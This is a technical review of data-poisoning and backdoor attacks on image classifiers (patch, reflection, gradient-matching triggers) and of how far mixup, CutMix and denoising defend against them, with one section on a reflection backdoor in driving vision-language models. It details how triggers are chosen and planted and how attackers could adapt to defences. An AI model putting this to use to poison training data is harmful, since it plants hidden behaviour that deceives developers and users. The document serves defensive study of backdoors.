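The two percentages in each row multiply to about 3.16%, so mixing makes the trigger fainter and spreads it over more images without changing the average amount of trigger in the training data. This helps only if the network does not learn faint triggers. It may learn them, since Li and colleagues planted a backdoor with a faint full-image pattern that worked on every triggered test image.

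Dilution is also supposed to act on the label. In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue this for semi-supervised learning, where only a few training images have labels and the network guesses the rest. They acknowledge that mixup leaves the trigger pattern intact. But when a poisoned bird image is blended with a horse, the trigger also appears with the label "horse". They argue that over many blends the trigger becomes associated with every class instead of one.

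Averaged over many blends, the target class still receives the largest share of the label when the trigger is present. With ten equally common classes and a trigger weight of 0.3, the target class receives 0.3 of the label from the poisoned image and, on average, a tenth of the remaining 0.7, for a total of 0.37. Each of the other nine classes averages only 0.07. The other image may be a horse in one blend and a ship or a truck in the next, so its share of the label is spread across the classes, while the target class receives at least 0.3 every time.

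Wang and colleagues dilute the trigger further by mixing each image with a trusted, labelled one and always giving the trusted image the larger weight, $\lambda' = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$. This keeps the trigger at half strength or less, but the same averages apply. They added this mixing mainly to recover clean accuracy after two other measures had weakened the backdoor.

### Does mixing smooth the trigger away?

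The second argument concerns how a network divides up the space of possible images. Borgnia and colleagues (2020) suggest that poisoning creates small "gerrymandered" regions, where an image gets the attacker's label although the images around it belong to another class. Mixup should remove these regions because it trains the network to change its output gradually between training images.

The evidence on backdoors points the other way. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, made 250 noisy copies of each test image and recorded the share $p_k$ of copies that the network assigned to each class $k$. They then calculated

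$$W = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is zero when all copies get the same answer and grows as the answers become more varied. If triggered images sat in small pockets, noise would often push them out and $W$ would be high. In fact $W$ was lower for triggered images than for clean ones, and it was lowest for the most reliable backdoors. Across 17 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between $W$ and the backdoor's success was −0.77.

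Triggered images therefore seem to lie in broad regions where little besides the trigger affects the network's output. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a patch attack still succeeded 100% of the time under heavy noise. The evidence from Grosse and colleagues is limited, however, because they stopped training their CIFAR-10 networks early, at about 60% clean accuracy, and because they moved images in random directions, whereas mixup smooths the path from one training image towards another. The pocket argument fits better with attacks that use no trigger and aim to get one particular test image misclassified.

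Even where pockets exist, mixup may not remove them. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) shows that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible classifier that is optimal for mixup also minimises the ordinary training loss, so it fits the original training images, including any poisoned ones. Exceptions can occur when a blend coincides with another training image, which is unlikely for photographs. But the theorem describes the best possible classifier, and real training can stop well short of it, as when mixup kept Zhang and colleagues' network from fitting the random labels.

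MaxUp has a more direct smoothing effect, at least for small random noise. Gong and colleagues proved that if the copies differ by Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss is

$$L(x,\theta) + c\,\lVert \nabla_x L(x,\theta) \rVert_2 + O(\sigma^2),$$

where $c$ grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log m}$. The middle term penalises a network whose loss changes quickly as the image changes. Averaging over the copies, as ordinary training does, produces no such term. The proof does not cover cutout, because a black square is a large change.

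### Why a trigger can survive mixup

Mixup has a more basic weakness as a defence against backdoors, which is that it always dilutes the trigger and the label together. Let $s$ be the total weight of the poisoned images in a blend. Every poisoned image has the target label, in dirty-label and clean-label attacks alike. The target class $t$ therefore receives

$$\tilde{y}_t = \sum_{i:\, y_i = t} \lambda_i \;\ge\; \sum_{i \text{ poisoned}} \lambda_i = s.$$

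The target label's share is always at least as large as the trigger's strength, so a yellow square at 70% strength comes with a label that is at least 70% "speed limit". If the attacker has poisoned every image in the target class, the share equals the strength, and the network could predict the share for "speed limit" from the brightness of the square alone.

According to Zhang and colleagues, mixup encourages a network to behave linearly between training images. A rule that raises the probability of "speed limit" in proportion to the strength of the square is linear in this sense. The probability reaches 100% when the square is at full strength, as it is in the images the attacker presents at test time.

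When mixup blends two images with $\alpha = 1$, the network also sees nearly undiluted triggers during training, because a poisoned image has a weight of at least 0.9 in a tenth of its blends. With four equally weighted images, a single poisoned image has a weight of only 0.25, so the network has to extrapolate to the full trigger. But to be useful, the network has to extrapolate to ordinary test images in the same way.

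Mixup may even make a constant trigger more attractive than the object itself. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, proved that for any network $g$ the mixup loss satisfies

$$\ell_{\text{mix}}(g) \ge \ell_{\min} + C\sum_{y_1,y_2}\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(g(Z_\lambda)\mid y_1,y_2,\lambda\big)\big],$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest possible loss, $C$ is a positive constant, $\pi(y)$ is the share of images in class $y$, and $Z_\lambda$ is a blend. The loss stays above its minimum as long as the network gives different answers to blends with the same two labels and the same weights. Stop signs vary in angle, lighting and background, so a network that relies on their appearance tends to give varying answers. A feature that is identical in every image of a class makes constant answers easy.

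Chidambaram and Ge proved a stronger result for linear models with two classes. As the variation in the more constant feature approaches zero, the best model under mixup stops using the more variable feature altogether. A model trained without mixup, but with a penalty on large parameters, still relies on the more variable feature if that feature separates the classes better.

They checked this on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles. In every training image they changed one colour value of the top-left pixel to a small number that identified the class, and they left the test images unchanged. Linear classifiers trained with mixup relied on that pixel and had high test error for every $\alpha$ they tried, up to 8. Classifiers trained with the parameter penalty did much better. A small neural network showed the same pattern on handwritten digits whose faint background colours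 identified the digit.

Chidambaram and Ge mention maliciously added patches as a possible case, but their experiments differ from most backdoor attacks. Every training image carried a marker, and they measured errors on images whose markers were missing or misleading rather than the success rate of a trigger. If an attacker poisons only 20% of the target class, the patch is not a constant feature of that class, so the theory applies most directly when the whole class is poisoned.

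Yun and colleagues give a related but weaker reason for concern. They suggest that mixup's blended images are ambiguous, which makes a classifier concentrate on small, distinctive regions, and a trigger patch is such a region. In their tests, mixup slightly lowered classifiers' accuracy at locating objects in ImageNet photographs, from 46.30% to 45.84%, but raised it from 37.12% to 41.73% with a different network on bird photographs.

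### How CutMix separates a patch from its label

CutMix sets the label by area, and a small patch takes up very little area. A 4 by 4 patch covers 1.6% of a 32 by 32 image. Suppose CutMix pastes a 16 by 16 box containing the whole patch from a poisoned speed-limit sign into an image of a stop sign. The patch appears at full strength, but the label is only 25% "speed limit". If a box of the same size from a stop sign covers the patch on a speed-limit sign, the patch is gone but the label is still 75% "speed limit". Mixup cannot produce either combination.

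How often they occur depends on where the patch is. The table gives the frequencies for a 4 by 4 patch in a corner, when $\lambda$ is uniformly random and the other image is clean and from a different class. These frequencies follow from the formula for the box, ignoring rounding to whole pixels.

| Role of the poisoned image | What happens to the patch | Share of cases | Average target-label weight |
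|---|---|---|---|
| Receives a box | Stays whole | 78% | 70% |
| Receives a box | Disappears completely | 12% | 62% |
| Supplies the box | Goes into the other image whole | 12% | 38% |
| Supplies the box | Stays behind completely | 78% | 30% |

In the remaining 10% of cases for each role, the box cuts through the patch. Since each image is used in both roles equally often, about 45% of these blends contain the whole patch, 45% contain none of it, and 10% contain part of it.

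These figures help compare two explanations of why CutMix might work. In 2020, Borgnia and colleagues suggested that it cuts patches apart. In *DP-InstaHide*, they instead attribute its effect to blends that contain part of a target-class image without the patch. For a corner patch, these patch-free blends are more than four times as common as blends with a fragment of the patch. For a patch in the middle of the image, about 35% of blends are patch-free and 30% contain a fragment. Patch-free blends matter most when the attacker has poisoned the whole target class, because under ordinary training or mixup the network would never see that class without the patch.

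*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) gives a simpler picture of this by rewriting the CutMix loss so that each blend has a single label. The image with that label keeps a random share of the area, averaging two thirds when $\alpha = 1$. A sign labelled "speed limit" has therefore often lost some of its features, sometimes including the patch, and the network has to use whatever remains.

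However, CutMix only weakens the association. In the corner example, the target class receives on average 66% of the label when the whole patch is present and 34% when it is absent. The patch still helps predict the label, but it is no longer enough on its own.

Trigger fragments may also preserve part of the backdoor. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) notes, citing earlier work, that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor in an image classifier.

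In a dirty-label attack, covering the patch, like cleaning it off, leaves a plain stop sign labelled mostly "speed limit", which may reduce clean accuracy.

Cutout can hide a patch but never pairs it with another class. A 16 by 16 square completely covers a 4 by 4 corner patch in only about 6% of placements. With MaxUp and four cutout copies, the patch is completely covered in at least one copy about 23% of the time. If the network relies on the patch, that copy will probably have the highest loss, so MaxUp would tend to select images that teach the network to classify without the patch.

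### What this predicts for reflections

A reflection covers the whole image, so CutMix can't easily separate it from its label. Whether a poisoned image keeps 75% of the area or supplies a box with 25%, it contributes roughly that share of both its reflection and its label. The match is imperfect because a reflection may be bright on one side and almost invisible on the other, but the reflection and label will usually increase or decrease together, as a patch and its label do under mixup. CutMix should therefore have less of an advantage over mixup against reflections than against patches, though this is a prediction from the mechanism, not an experimental finding.

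Mixup's effect on reflections is harder to predict. It makes them fainter, but the attack already uses strengths from 0.05 to 0.4, and an even two-way blend reduces a reflection of strength 0.2 to 0.1. However, the argument that mixup favours constant features is weaker here, because the attacker varies the reflection from image to image.

Mixup also creates many overlays. A blend of 85% stop sign and 15% roundabout sign looks much like a stop sign behind glass with a faint reflection. With two images and $\alpha = 1$, the fainter image has a weight between 0.05 and 0.4 in 70% of all blends. Most of these overlays have nothing to do with the target class, so the network might learn that a faint second image is little evidence that the answer is "speed limit". If so, mixup could work better against reflections than against patches, since it does not add yellow squares to clean images, though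 this too is a prediction.

Mixup also labels each overlay according to what it shows, which trains the network to recognise faint second images. If the attacker's reflections all come from a distinctive set of photographs, such as street scenes, the network could learn to tell them apart from mixup's overlays. A single fixed pattern blended over every poisoned image, as in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, would be even easier to tell apart, so any protection from mixup's overlays should be weakest against it.

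## Experiments with mixup and CutMix on patch triggers

If mixup always ties the strength of a patch to the attacker's label, it should do little against a patch that appears on every image of the target class. CutMix, which can separate the two, should do much better. A group based mainly at the University of Maryland tested both methods on the same patches in studies from 2020 and 2021.

### Patching one class of CIFAR-10

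In the 2020 study, Borgnia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They picked a target class at random, added 4 by 4 patches to its training images and left all labels unchanged, so this was a clean-label attack. They then patched test images from one other class and measured how many the network assigned to the target class. In one version they patched all 5,000 training images of the target class (10% of the training set), and in the other they patched 500 (1%).

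The extended study, *DP-InstaHide*, averaged 20 runs instead of four, with different pairs of classes. Borgnia and colleagues used patches of random pixels, placed at a random position in each image.

| Target class patched | Training | Attack success, 2020 (%) | Clean accuracy, 2020 (%) | Attack success, 2021 (%) | Clean accuracy, 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | Ordinary | 100 | 85 | 98.3 | 85.0 |
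| All images | Mixup | 100 | 85 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| All images | CutMix | 36 | 94 | 14.1 | 94.2 |
| 10% of images | Ordinary | 57 | 94 | 45.6 | 94.3 |
| 10% of images | Mixup | 42 | 95 | 23.9 | 94.4 |
| 10% of images | CutMix | 23 | 95 | 7.0 | 95.1 |

CutMix had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, but the size of its effect differs a lot between the studies. The 2021 figures deserve more weight, since one unusual pair of classes can considerably shift an average of four runs. The same group produced both sets of figures, so the 2021 set is not an independent replication. Even the 7.0% is well above the rate expected from ordinary mistakes, since a network with 95% clean accuracy assigns images of one class to any particular other class only about 0.6% of the time on average.

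CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that is otherwise about 94% accurate but fails on every image of one class would score about 85%. The ordinary network had this clean accuracy when the attacker patched the whole target class. It had apparently learned to recognise the patch and almost nothing else about the class, so it failed on the class's unpatched test images. Mixup did not fix this. CutMix restored accuracy to 94%, which supports the explanation in *DP-InstaHide* that the network learns from pieces of target-class images without the patch. In the 2020 abstract, Borgnia and colleagues present the recovery as a 9% increase in validation accuracy, but nearly all of it repairs damage from the attack. When only 10% of the class was patched, CutMix added about one percentage point.

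Mixup's failure in the first setting follows from its label rule, because no clean target-class images remain. When 90% of the class is clean, the network can learn to recognise the class from its objects, which weakens the attack even under ordinary training. Mixup weakens it further, probably because patches appear in only about 2% of two-way blends and are usually faded, while the objects already explain most of the label. The experiments do not isolate that cause.

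Both abstracts make broader claims than these results support. According to the 2020 abstract, "strong data augmentations, such as mixup and CutMix" reduce the threat of backdoors. Mixup and random noise, according to the 2021 abstract, "nullify poison attacks while enduring only a small accuracy trade-off", but mixup left attack success at 99.8% in that study's harder patch experiment.

Later publications repeated the general claim. *Survey* (2021), a review of image-mixing methods, describes backdoor attacks as ineffective against networks trained with CutMix and mixup. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) cites earlier work as showing that methods like mixup can mitigate backdoors. Neither paper mentions that mixup can fail completely.

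In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia and colleagues also compared mixing with two defences that try to filter out poisoned images. Both examine the internal features of a network trained on the suspect data. Spectral Signatures removes images that stand out along the features' main direction of variation, and Activation Clustering divides the features into groups and looks for a group of poisoned images. With 10% of the target class patched, the attack success rate was 48.3% with Spectral Signatures and 44.0% with Activation Clustering, almost the same as the 45.6% without a defence. Clean accuracy fell to 92.3% and 89.4%, since the filters also removed useful images. Neither filter applies when the attacker has patched the whole class, because no normal images remain to compare with the poisoned ones.

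### Clean-label and hidden-trigger attacks

Besides the simple random-patch attack above, Borgnia and colleagues tested two attacks in which the attacker calculates changes to the training images. The clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues makes images harder to recognise before adding a patch. The hidden-trigger attack slightly alters correctly labelled target-class images so that their representations inside the network resemble those of patched images from another class. The training images contain no visible patch, but the attacker uses the real patch at test time.

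| Attack | No defence (%) | Spectral Signatures (%) | Activation Clustering (%) | Mixup (%) | CutMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 65 | 60 | 45 | 25 | 15 |
| Hidden-trigger | 60 | 65 | 55 | 20 | 10 |

In these experiments, mixup helped nearly as much as CutMix. Each figure is an average of 20 runs and a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with scoring each run as a single success or failure. If so, CutMix beat mixup by only two runs in each row, too few to rank them. Both methods beat no defence by eight to ten runs, so that advantage is more reliable.

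It is less clear how much the mixing helped, because these two attacks are fragile. Borgnia and colleagues ran them in the testing framework from *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), where close reconstructions of the original experiments succeeded 86% of the time for the clean-label attack and 69% for the hidden-trigger attack. The clean-label experiment used 500 poisoned images and a 3 by 3 patch, and trained a network from scratch. The hidden-trigger experiment used 800 poisoned images and an 8 by 8 patch, and retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on CIFAR-10.

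Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested all the attacks under the same conditions, with 5 by 5 patches, smaller changes to the images, and networks trained from scratch. The clean-label attack succeeded in 1.00% of trials and the hidden-trigger attack in 2.67%. Random flips and crops, which most developers use anyway, greatly reduced the success of every attack they studied. Mixup and CutMix may therefore have stopped these attacks partly because almost any change to training stops them.

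The same study found that larger patches make backdoors much more reliable. This may help explain why Borgnia and colleagues' plain patches worked about half the time with 10% of the target class poisoned, while Turner and colleagues had little success with plain patches even at 25%.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Neither Maryland study included an adaptive version of the patch attack. Both did test one for Witches' Brew, a poisoning attack without a trigger. The attacker wants the trained network to misclassify one particular test image and never alters that image. Instead, the attacker changes 1% of the training images by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. The changes $\Delta$ minimise

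$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{target}} \cdot g_{\text{poison}}(\Delta)}{\lVert g_{\text{target}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{poison}}(\Delta) \rVert}.$$

Here $g_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient of the loss that would train the network to give the wrong answer for the chosen image, and $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the gradient from the poisoned training images. When the two point the same way, ordinary training on the poisoned images also pushes the network towards the wrong answer.

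The attacker has to calculate these gradients on their own network. The basic attack uses a network trained in the ordinary way. For the adaptive attack, Borgnia and colleagues trained the network with the same mixing method as the defender. The success rates below, from the 2020 study, are the share of runs in which the chosen image received the wrong label. MaxUp here uses four cutout copies of each image.

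| Training | Basic attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90 | 90 | 92.08 |
| Two-way mixup | 45 | 72 | 91.50 |
| Four-way mixup | 5 | 55 | 87.45 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.62 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81.25 | 91.64 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5 | 20 | 86.05 |

Four-way mixup appeared almost perfect only when the attacker had not adapted to it, and it lowered clean accuracy by nearly five percentage points. MaxUp was the most effective defence against the adaptive attack but lowered clean accuracy by six points. No method that hardly affected clean accuracy kept the adaptive attack's success rate below 60%.

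Against CutMix, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the basic one. Borgnia and colleagues suggest this is because an attacker cannot know in advance where the boxes will fall. But an attacker who knows about CutMix can still choose the basic attack, which succeeded 75% of the time. By that measure, CutMix was no better than two-way mixup. The averages are also rough. They are reported as averages over 20 runs, but 20 successes or failures cannot average 81.25%. That figure matches 13 out of 16, so some averages may rest on fewer runs.

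*DP-InstaHide* repeats most of these results, with 72.73% for the adaptive attack on two-way mixup, and adds a test on ImageNet. In that test, the basic attack succeeded in nine of ten runs without mixing, five of ten with two-way mixup and three of ten with four-way mixup. Borgnia and colleagues also found that adding strong enough random noise to MaxUp's images completely stopped the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10. They tested two older attacks without triggers as well. Mixup and CutMix each cut the success rate of Poison Frogs from 80% to 5%, but Convex Polytope only fell from 95% to 70% with mixup and 50% with CutMix.

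These results do not transfer directly to patches. Witches' Brew depends on many small changes that the attacker calculates for a particular way of training. Mixing disturbs this calculation, and the attacker recovers by repeating it on a network trained with mixing. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), a study of defences against poisoning by some of the same researchers, also reports that this is the best adaptation. A plain patch needs no such calculation, and because the pattern is the same at training and test time, the network can learn it as a general rule instead of an exception for one image. This difference probably explains why mixup did better than CutMix against the basic form of Witches' Brew but much worse against patches.

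An attacker who expected CutMix would change the patch, for example by repeating a small one in a grid over the whole image. CutMix could then no longer easily separate the trigger from its label, as with a reflection. The Maryland experiments did not test this.

*Sleeper Agent* (2021) is the closest counterpart to Witches' Brew that uses a trigger, and it plants its backdoor with the same gradient matching. The attacker makes small changes to 1% of the training images, none of which contains the patch, and the trained network misclassifies patched images from one class. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the attack success rate was 85.27% without a defence and 69.75% with mixup. Clean accuracy with mixup was 91.32%, about one point lower than without it. The margins of error on the success rates are about 6 and 11 points, so mixup may have had little effect, even though the attack had not been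 adapted to it.

In that test the filtering defences did better than mixup, the reverse of the result in *DP-InstaHide*. Spectral Signatures reduced attack success to 37.17% with 89.94% clean accuracy. Activation Clustering reduced it to 15.17%, but clean accuracy dropped to 72.38%. *Sleeper Agent* also confirms that the older attacks are fragile. Even without a defence, the clean-label and hidden-trigger attacks succeeded on average only 3.66% and 4.09% of the time when 1% of the training images were poisoned and networks were trained from scratch.

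### What later measurements add

The Maryland results are five to six years old and come from experiments on small images with one network design. Later work supports the finding that CutMix can weaken patches, but at least one set of measurements contradicts the claim that it generally does.

The closest support comes from *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. The attacker put a 4 by 4 patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a small Firefox logo, on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which would be half of the target class if all the patched images came from it. The defence pasted pieces of other training images into each image, which the paper treats as equivalent to CutMix.

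| Training | Attack success, checkerboard (%) | Attack success, logo (%) | Clean accuracy, both patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.89 | 79.68 | 91.77 and 91.67 |
| Pasted noise | 29.77 | 66.06 | 92.00 and 91.88 |
| Pasted pieces of images | 25.80 | 25.62 | 91.41 and 91.15 |

Pasted noise mainly protected against the trigger that looked like noise, while pasted pieces of real images protected equally well against both triggers. Training took no longer than usual, but about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 7.0% and 14.1% in *DP-InstaHide*.

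CutMix also helped in self-supervised learning, where a network first learns from images without labels. In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023), a variant called i-CutMix reduced attack success to a low level when 0.5% or 1% of the images were poisoned. It also gave better accuracy than PatchSearch, which searches for and removes poisoned images.

*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) provides contrary evidence, with CutMix as a baseline. The *BadNets* patch attack still succeeded 87.1% of the time with CutMix, at 97.7% clean accuracy. Attack success was 70.6% for WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, and 99.9% for BATT, which uses a transformation such as a rotation as its trigger. CutMix has no obvious way to separate a warp or a rotation from its label, so those two results are less surprising than the patch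 result.

One likely reason for the difference is that the attacks label their patched images differently. The Maryland patches were on correctly labelled images, so a network could fit the training data well while ignoring the patch. *BadNets* is normally a dirty-label attack, in which only the patch explains the false labels. CutMix hides the patch in some blends, but whenever the patch is visible it remains the best predictor of the attacker's label. No experiment described here tests this explanation by comparing CutMix on the same patch with correct and with false labels.

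The implementation may also affect the results. *BackdoorBox* includes CutMix as a ready-made defence, and its example applies it to every batch for 200 passes over the data. The patch experiments in *DP-InstaHide* used 80 passes. Some implementations mix only a random share of the batches.

Most later results for mixup on patch triggers come from attempts to repair a network that already has a backdoor. The defender trains the network a little further on clean images, so mixup no longer blends any triggers and can only help the network forget the backdoor. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10 with three 3 by 3 triggers and compared mixup with cutout squares of the same size.

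| Trigger | Attack success before repair (%) | After mixup (%) | After cutout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 100 | 68.22 | 28.17 |
| Trojan, a calculated square | 100 | 96.20 | 50.22 |
| Clean-label | 99.21 | 93.77 | 73.33 |

Mixup also reduced clean accuracy by five to nine percentage points, while cutout reduced it by one to three. *Neural Attention Distillation* concludes that such methods help only when the altered images resemble the trigger. This fits the cutout result, since a missing square looks something like a patch. In *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024), mixup is one part of a larger repair method. Replacing it with CutMix made little difference against *BadNets* but gave much worse results against a pattern blended over the whole image. These results don't show how well mixup or CutMix prevents a backdoor from forming.

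Vision transformers are a more important gap in the evidence. These networks process an image as a sequence of small squares, and common recipes for training them already include both mixup and CutMix. If mixing worked as a general defence, developers who follow those recipes would already have some protection. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, showed that such networks can acquire backdoors from poisoned data. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) found patch attacks slightly more successful on them than on convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet-18. But comparing kinds of network doesn't measure the protection from mixing. That would require training the same transformer on the same poisoned images with and without it.

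Developers also have to trust the code that does the mixing. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) describes attacks hidden in augmentation software, including one that uses CutMix. CutMix normally changes labels, so a developer who checks the altered labels would find it harder to notice the tampering.

Mixup and CutMix may now be dropping out of comparisons as standalone defences. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests ten earlier defences against ten attacks, but neither mixup nor CutMix alone. The closest defence it tests is from *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2023), which uses its own form of mixing, AttentionMix, as part of a larger training procedure.

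## Experiments with denoising and mixup on reflection triggers

There is much less evidence on reflection triggers than on patches. Only one experiment seems to have tried both denoising and mixup against a reflection trigger. The attack's inventors ran it to show that the attack survives existing defences, and they published the results in a short supplementary table. The conclusions we can draw from this table depend on how the attacker chooses the reflections, what the network learns from them, and whether each defence changed the training or only the test images.

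### How the attacker makes and chooses reflections

Liu and colleagues, who call their attack Refool, model a photograph taken through glass as

$$x' = x + x_R \otimes k.$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x_R$ is the photograph that supplies the reflection, and $k$ is a filter. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel of the photograph with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The attacker picks one of three kinds of filter at random for each poisoned image.

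If the reflected scene and the object behind the glass are both in focus, the filter just multiplies the reflection by the strength $\alpha$, as in the simplest form, $x + \alpha r$. If the camera focuses on the object alone, the reflection is blurred, and the filter is a Gaussian blur with $\sigma$ between 1 and 5. Thick glass reflects light from more than one surface and produces a doubled image, so the filter adds two copies of the photograph, 3 to 8 pixels apart, with a strength between 0.15 and 0.35.

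On German traffic signs, the attack success rate was 87.30% with sharp reflections only, 90.46% with blurred ones, 90.33% with doubled ones, and 91.67% with a random mixture. The result for blurred reflections is a bad sign for denoising. At its strongest, the blur removes nearly all fine detail from the reflection, so the network must be able to recognise the trigger from broad shapes and shading, which mild filters leave almost unchanged.

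Not every photograph makes a good trigger, so Liu and colleagues searched for effective ones. They started with 5,000 random pictures from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. In each round, they added 200 candidate reflections to 200 images of the target class, one to each, and trained a trial network on the result. They then laid each candidate over validation images from the other classes and counted how often the network gave the target class $t$:

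$$W_i = \sum_{x \in D_{\text{val}}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x + x_R^i \otimes k) = t\big].$$

The 200 photographs with the highest scores went into the next round. Photographs not used in a round received the median score, so they could replace weaker candidates. On the German signs, the search found effective reflections within nine rounds.

To poison the training data, the attacker takes an image from the target class, picks one of the selected photographs at random, applies one of the filters to it and adds the result to the image. The attacker repeats this until 20% of the class's images contain a reflection, and never changes a label. Liu and colleagues ran the search once, on the German signs, and reused those reflections on every other dataset. An attacker can therefore choose the reflections without seeing the victim's data, and needs access to it only to insert the poisoned images.

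### Attack success and a weak patch baseline

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on traffic signs from three countries, celebrity faces from PubFig, and 12 classes from ImageNet. They also trained a DenseNet, another convolutional network, on the ImageNet images. The table also includes the clean accuracy they measured for the same networks without poisoning.

| Dataset | Share of whole training set poisoned (%) | Clean accuracy, no attack (%) | Clean accuracy, reflection attack (%) | Attack success, reflections (%) | Attack success, *BadNets* patch (%) |
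|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs (GTSRB) | 3.16 | 87.40 | 86.30 | 91.67 | 24.12 |
| Belgian signs (BelgiumTSC) | 2.31 | 99.89 | 99.51 | 85.70 | 11.40 |
| Chinese signs (CTSRD) | 0.91 | 97.11 | 95.01 | 91.70 | 25.24 |
| PubFig | 0.57 | 91.31 | 91.12 | 81.30 | 42.86 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 3.27 | 91.78 | 90.32 | 82.11 | 15.77 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 3.27 | 93.01 | 92.63 | 75.16 | 20.14 |

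The reflection attack succeeded on 75% to 92% of test images and never cost more than 2.1 percentage points of clean accuracy. On the German signs, poisoning more of the target class raised the success rate until about 40% of the class carried reflections, after which it levelled off. (The poisoning rate for ImageNet is about twice what 20% of an average class would give. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

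The patch success rates of 11% to 43% are surprisingly low. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, a *BadNets* patch on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images succeeded every time. The lower rates look more like those that Turner and colleagues found for plain patches on correctly labelled images. Liu and colleagues list *BadNets* as an attack with false labels and write that they used its default settings. However, a note to their results describes poisoning 20% of the target class, which suggests that they kept the labels correct. If so, the comparison shows that reflections work much better than plain patches when the attacker cannot change labels, but not that they are stronger triggers in general.

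The experiments also didn't test how an unpoisoned network classifies images with reflections. Real reflections can mislead such a network. In an example from the supplement to *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), a network classified a black bear as a rocking chair with 82% confidence. Some of the successful attacks may therefore be ordinary mistakes that happened to fall on the target class. Their share is probably small, because ordinary mistakes would be spread over many classes, but the missing test would have measured it.

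### Reflections in general or particular photographs

The main experiments use reflections from the same selected set on both the training and test images. A high success rate could mean that the network reacts to any reflection, or only that it has memorised certain photographs. Mixup should help more in the first case, since it trains the network on many faint overlays unrelated to the target class.

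The dataset sizes give a partial answer. The Chinese set has 2,028 training images, so the 0.91% that were poisoned number about 18. If each received one reflection from the 200 selected photographs, training included at most 18 of those photographs, and more than 90% were new to the network at test time. The attack still succeeded on 91.70% of images. On the face dataset, with about 30 poisoned images, it succeeded on 81.30%. The network must have learned something that the selected reflections have in common.

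Other reflections may not work as triggers. The selection favours photographs that act as triggers on many images, and these may share a property that most reflections lack, such as strong contrast or large bright areas. Liu and colleagues did not test the trained networks on photographs from outside the selected set, or on images with real reflections. Either test would also have shown how often the backdoor is triggered by accident. A backdoor that reacted to ordinary reflections, such as those in shop windows, would be more dangerous but also easier to notice.

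A later attack on a different kind of model provides more direct evidence. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked models that answer written questions about driving scenes. They added reflections of one type of object, such as bicycles or cars, to 10% of the training images and put a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answers. They wanted the model to respond too slowly when an image contained a reflection.

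They then trained a model with reflections of one type of object and tested it with reflections of another. A backdoor trained on bicycles also worked well with motorbikes, and vice versa. Unrelated objects gave much lower success rates, though sometimes above zero. The model had apparently learned to respond partly to the particular shape and partly to the presence of an unusual overlay.

The attack was much weaker than the one on classifiers. On the larger of the two models, it succeeded 13% to 43% of the time, depending on the object and the added passage. Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 20% of the training images increased the success rate for bicycles from 2.87% to 70.92%. These models also differ greatly from image classifiers, so the transfer results can only suggest what a ResNet learns from reflections. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested no defences, but they propose training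 the model on harmless reflections with normal answers, which resembles what mixup does by accident.

### What denoising and mixup achieved

In the supplement, Liu and colleagues tested four of the denoising transformations that Guo and colleagues had used against adversarial examples, along with mixup and a method for removing reflections. They applied the denoising transformations only to test images, with and without reflections. For mixup, they retrained the network on the poisoned data using the default setting. For reflection removal, they cleaned the training data and then retrained the network.

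| Defence | What it changed | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 86.30 | 91.67 |
| Image quilting | Test images | 11.35 | 89.09 |
| Total variation denoising | Test images | 85.43 | 89.84 |
| JPEG compression | Test images | 86.57 | 90.98 |
| Pixel quantization | Test images | 86.30 | 91.01 |
| Mixup | Training | 87.79 | 87.08 |
| Reflection removal | Training images | 86.41 | 85.01 |

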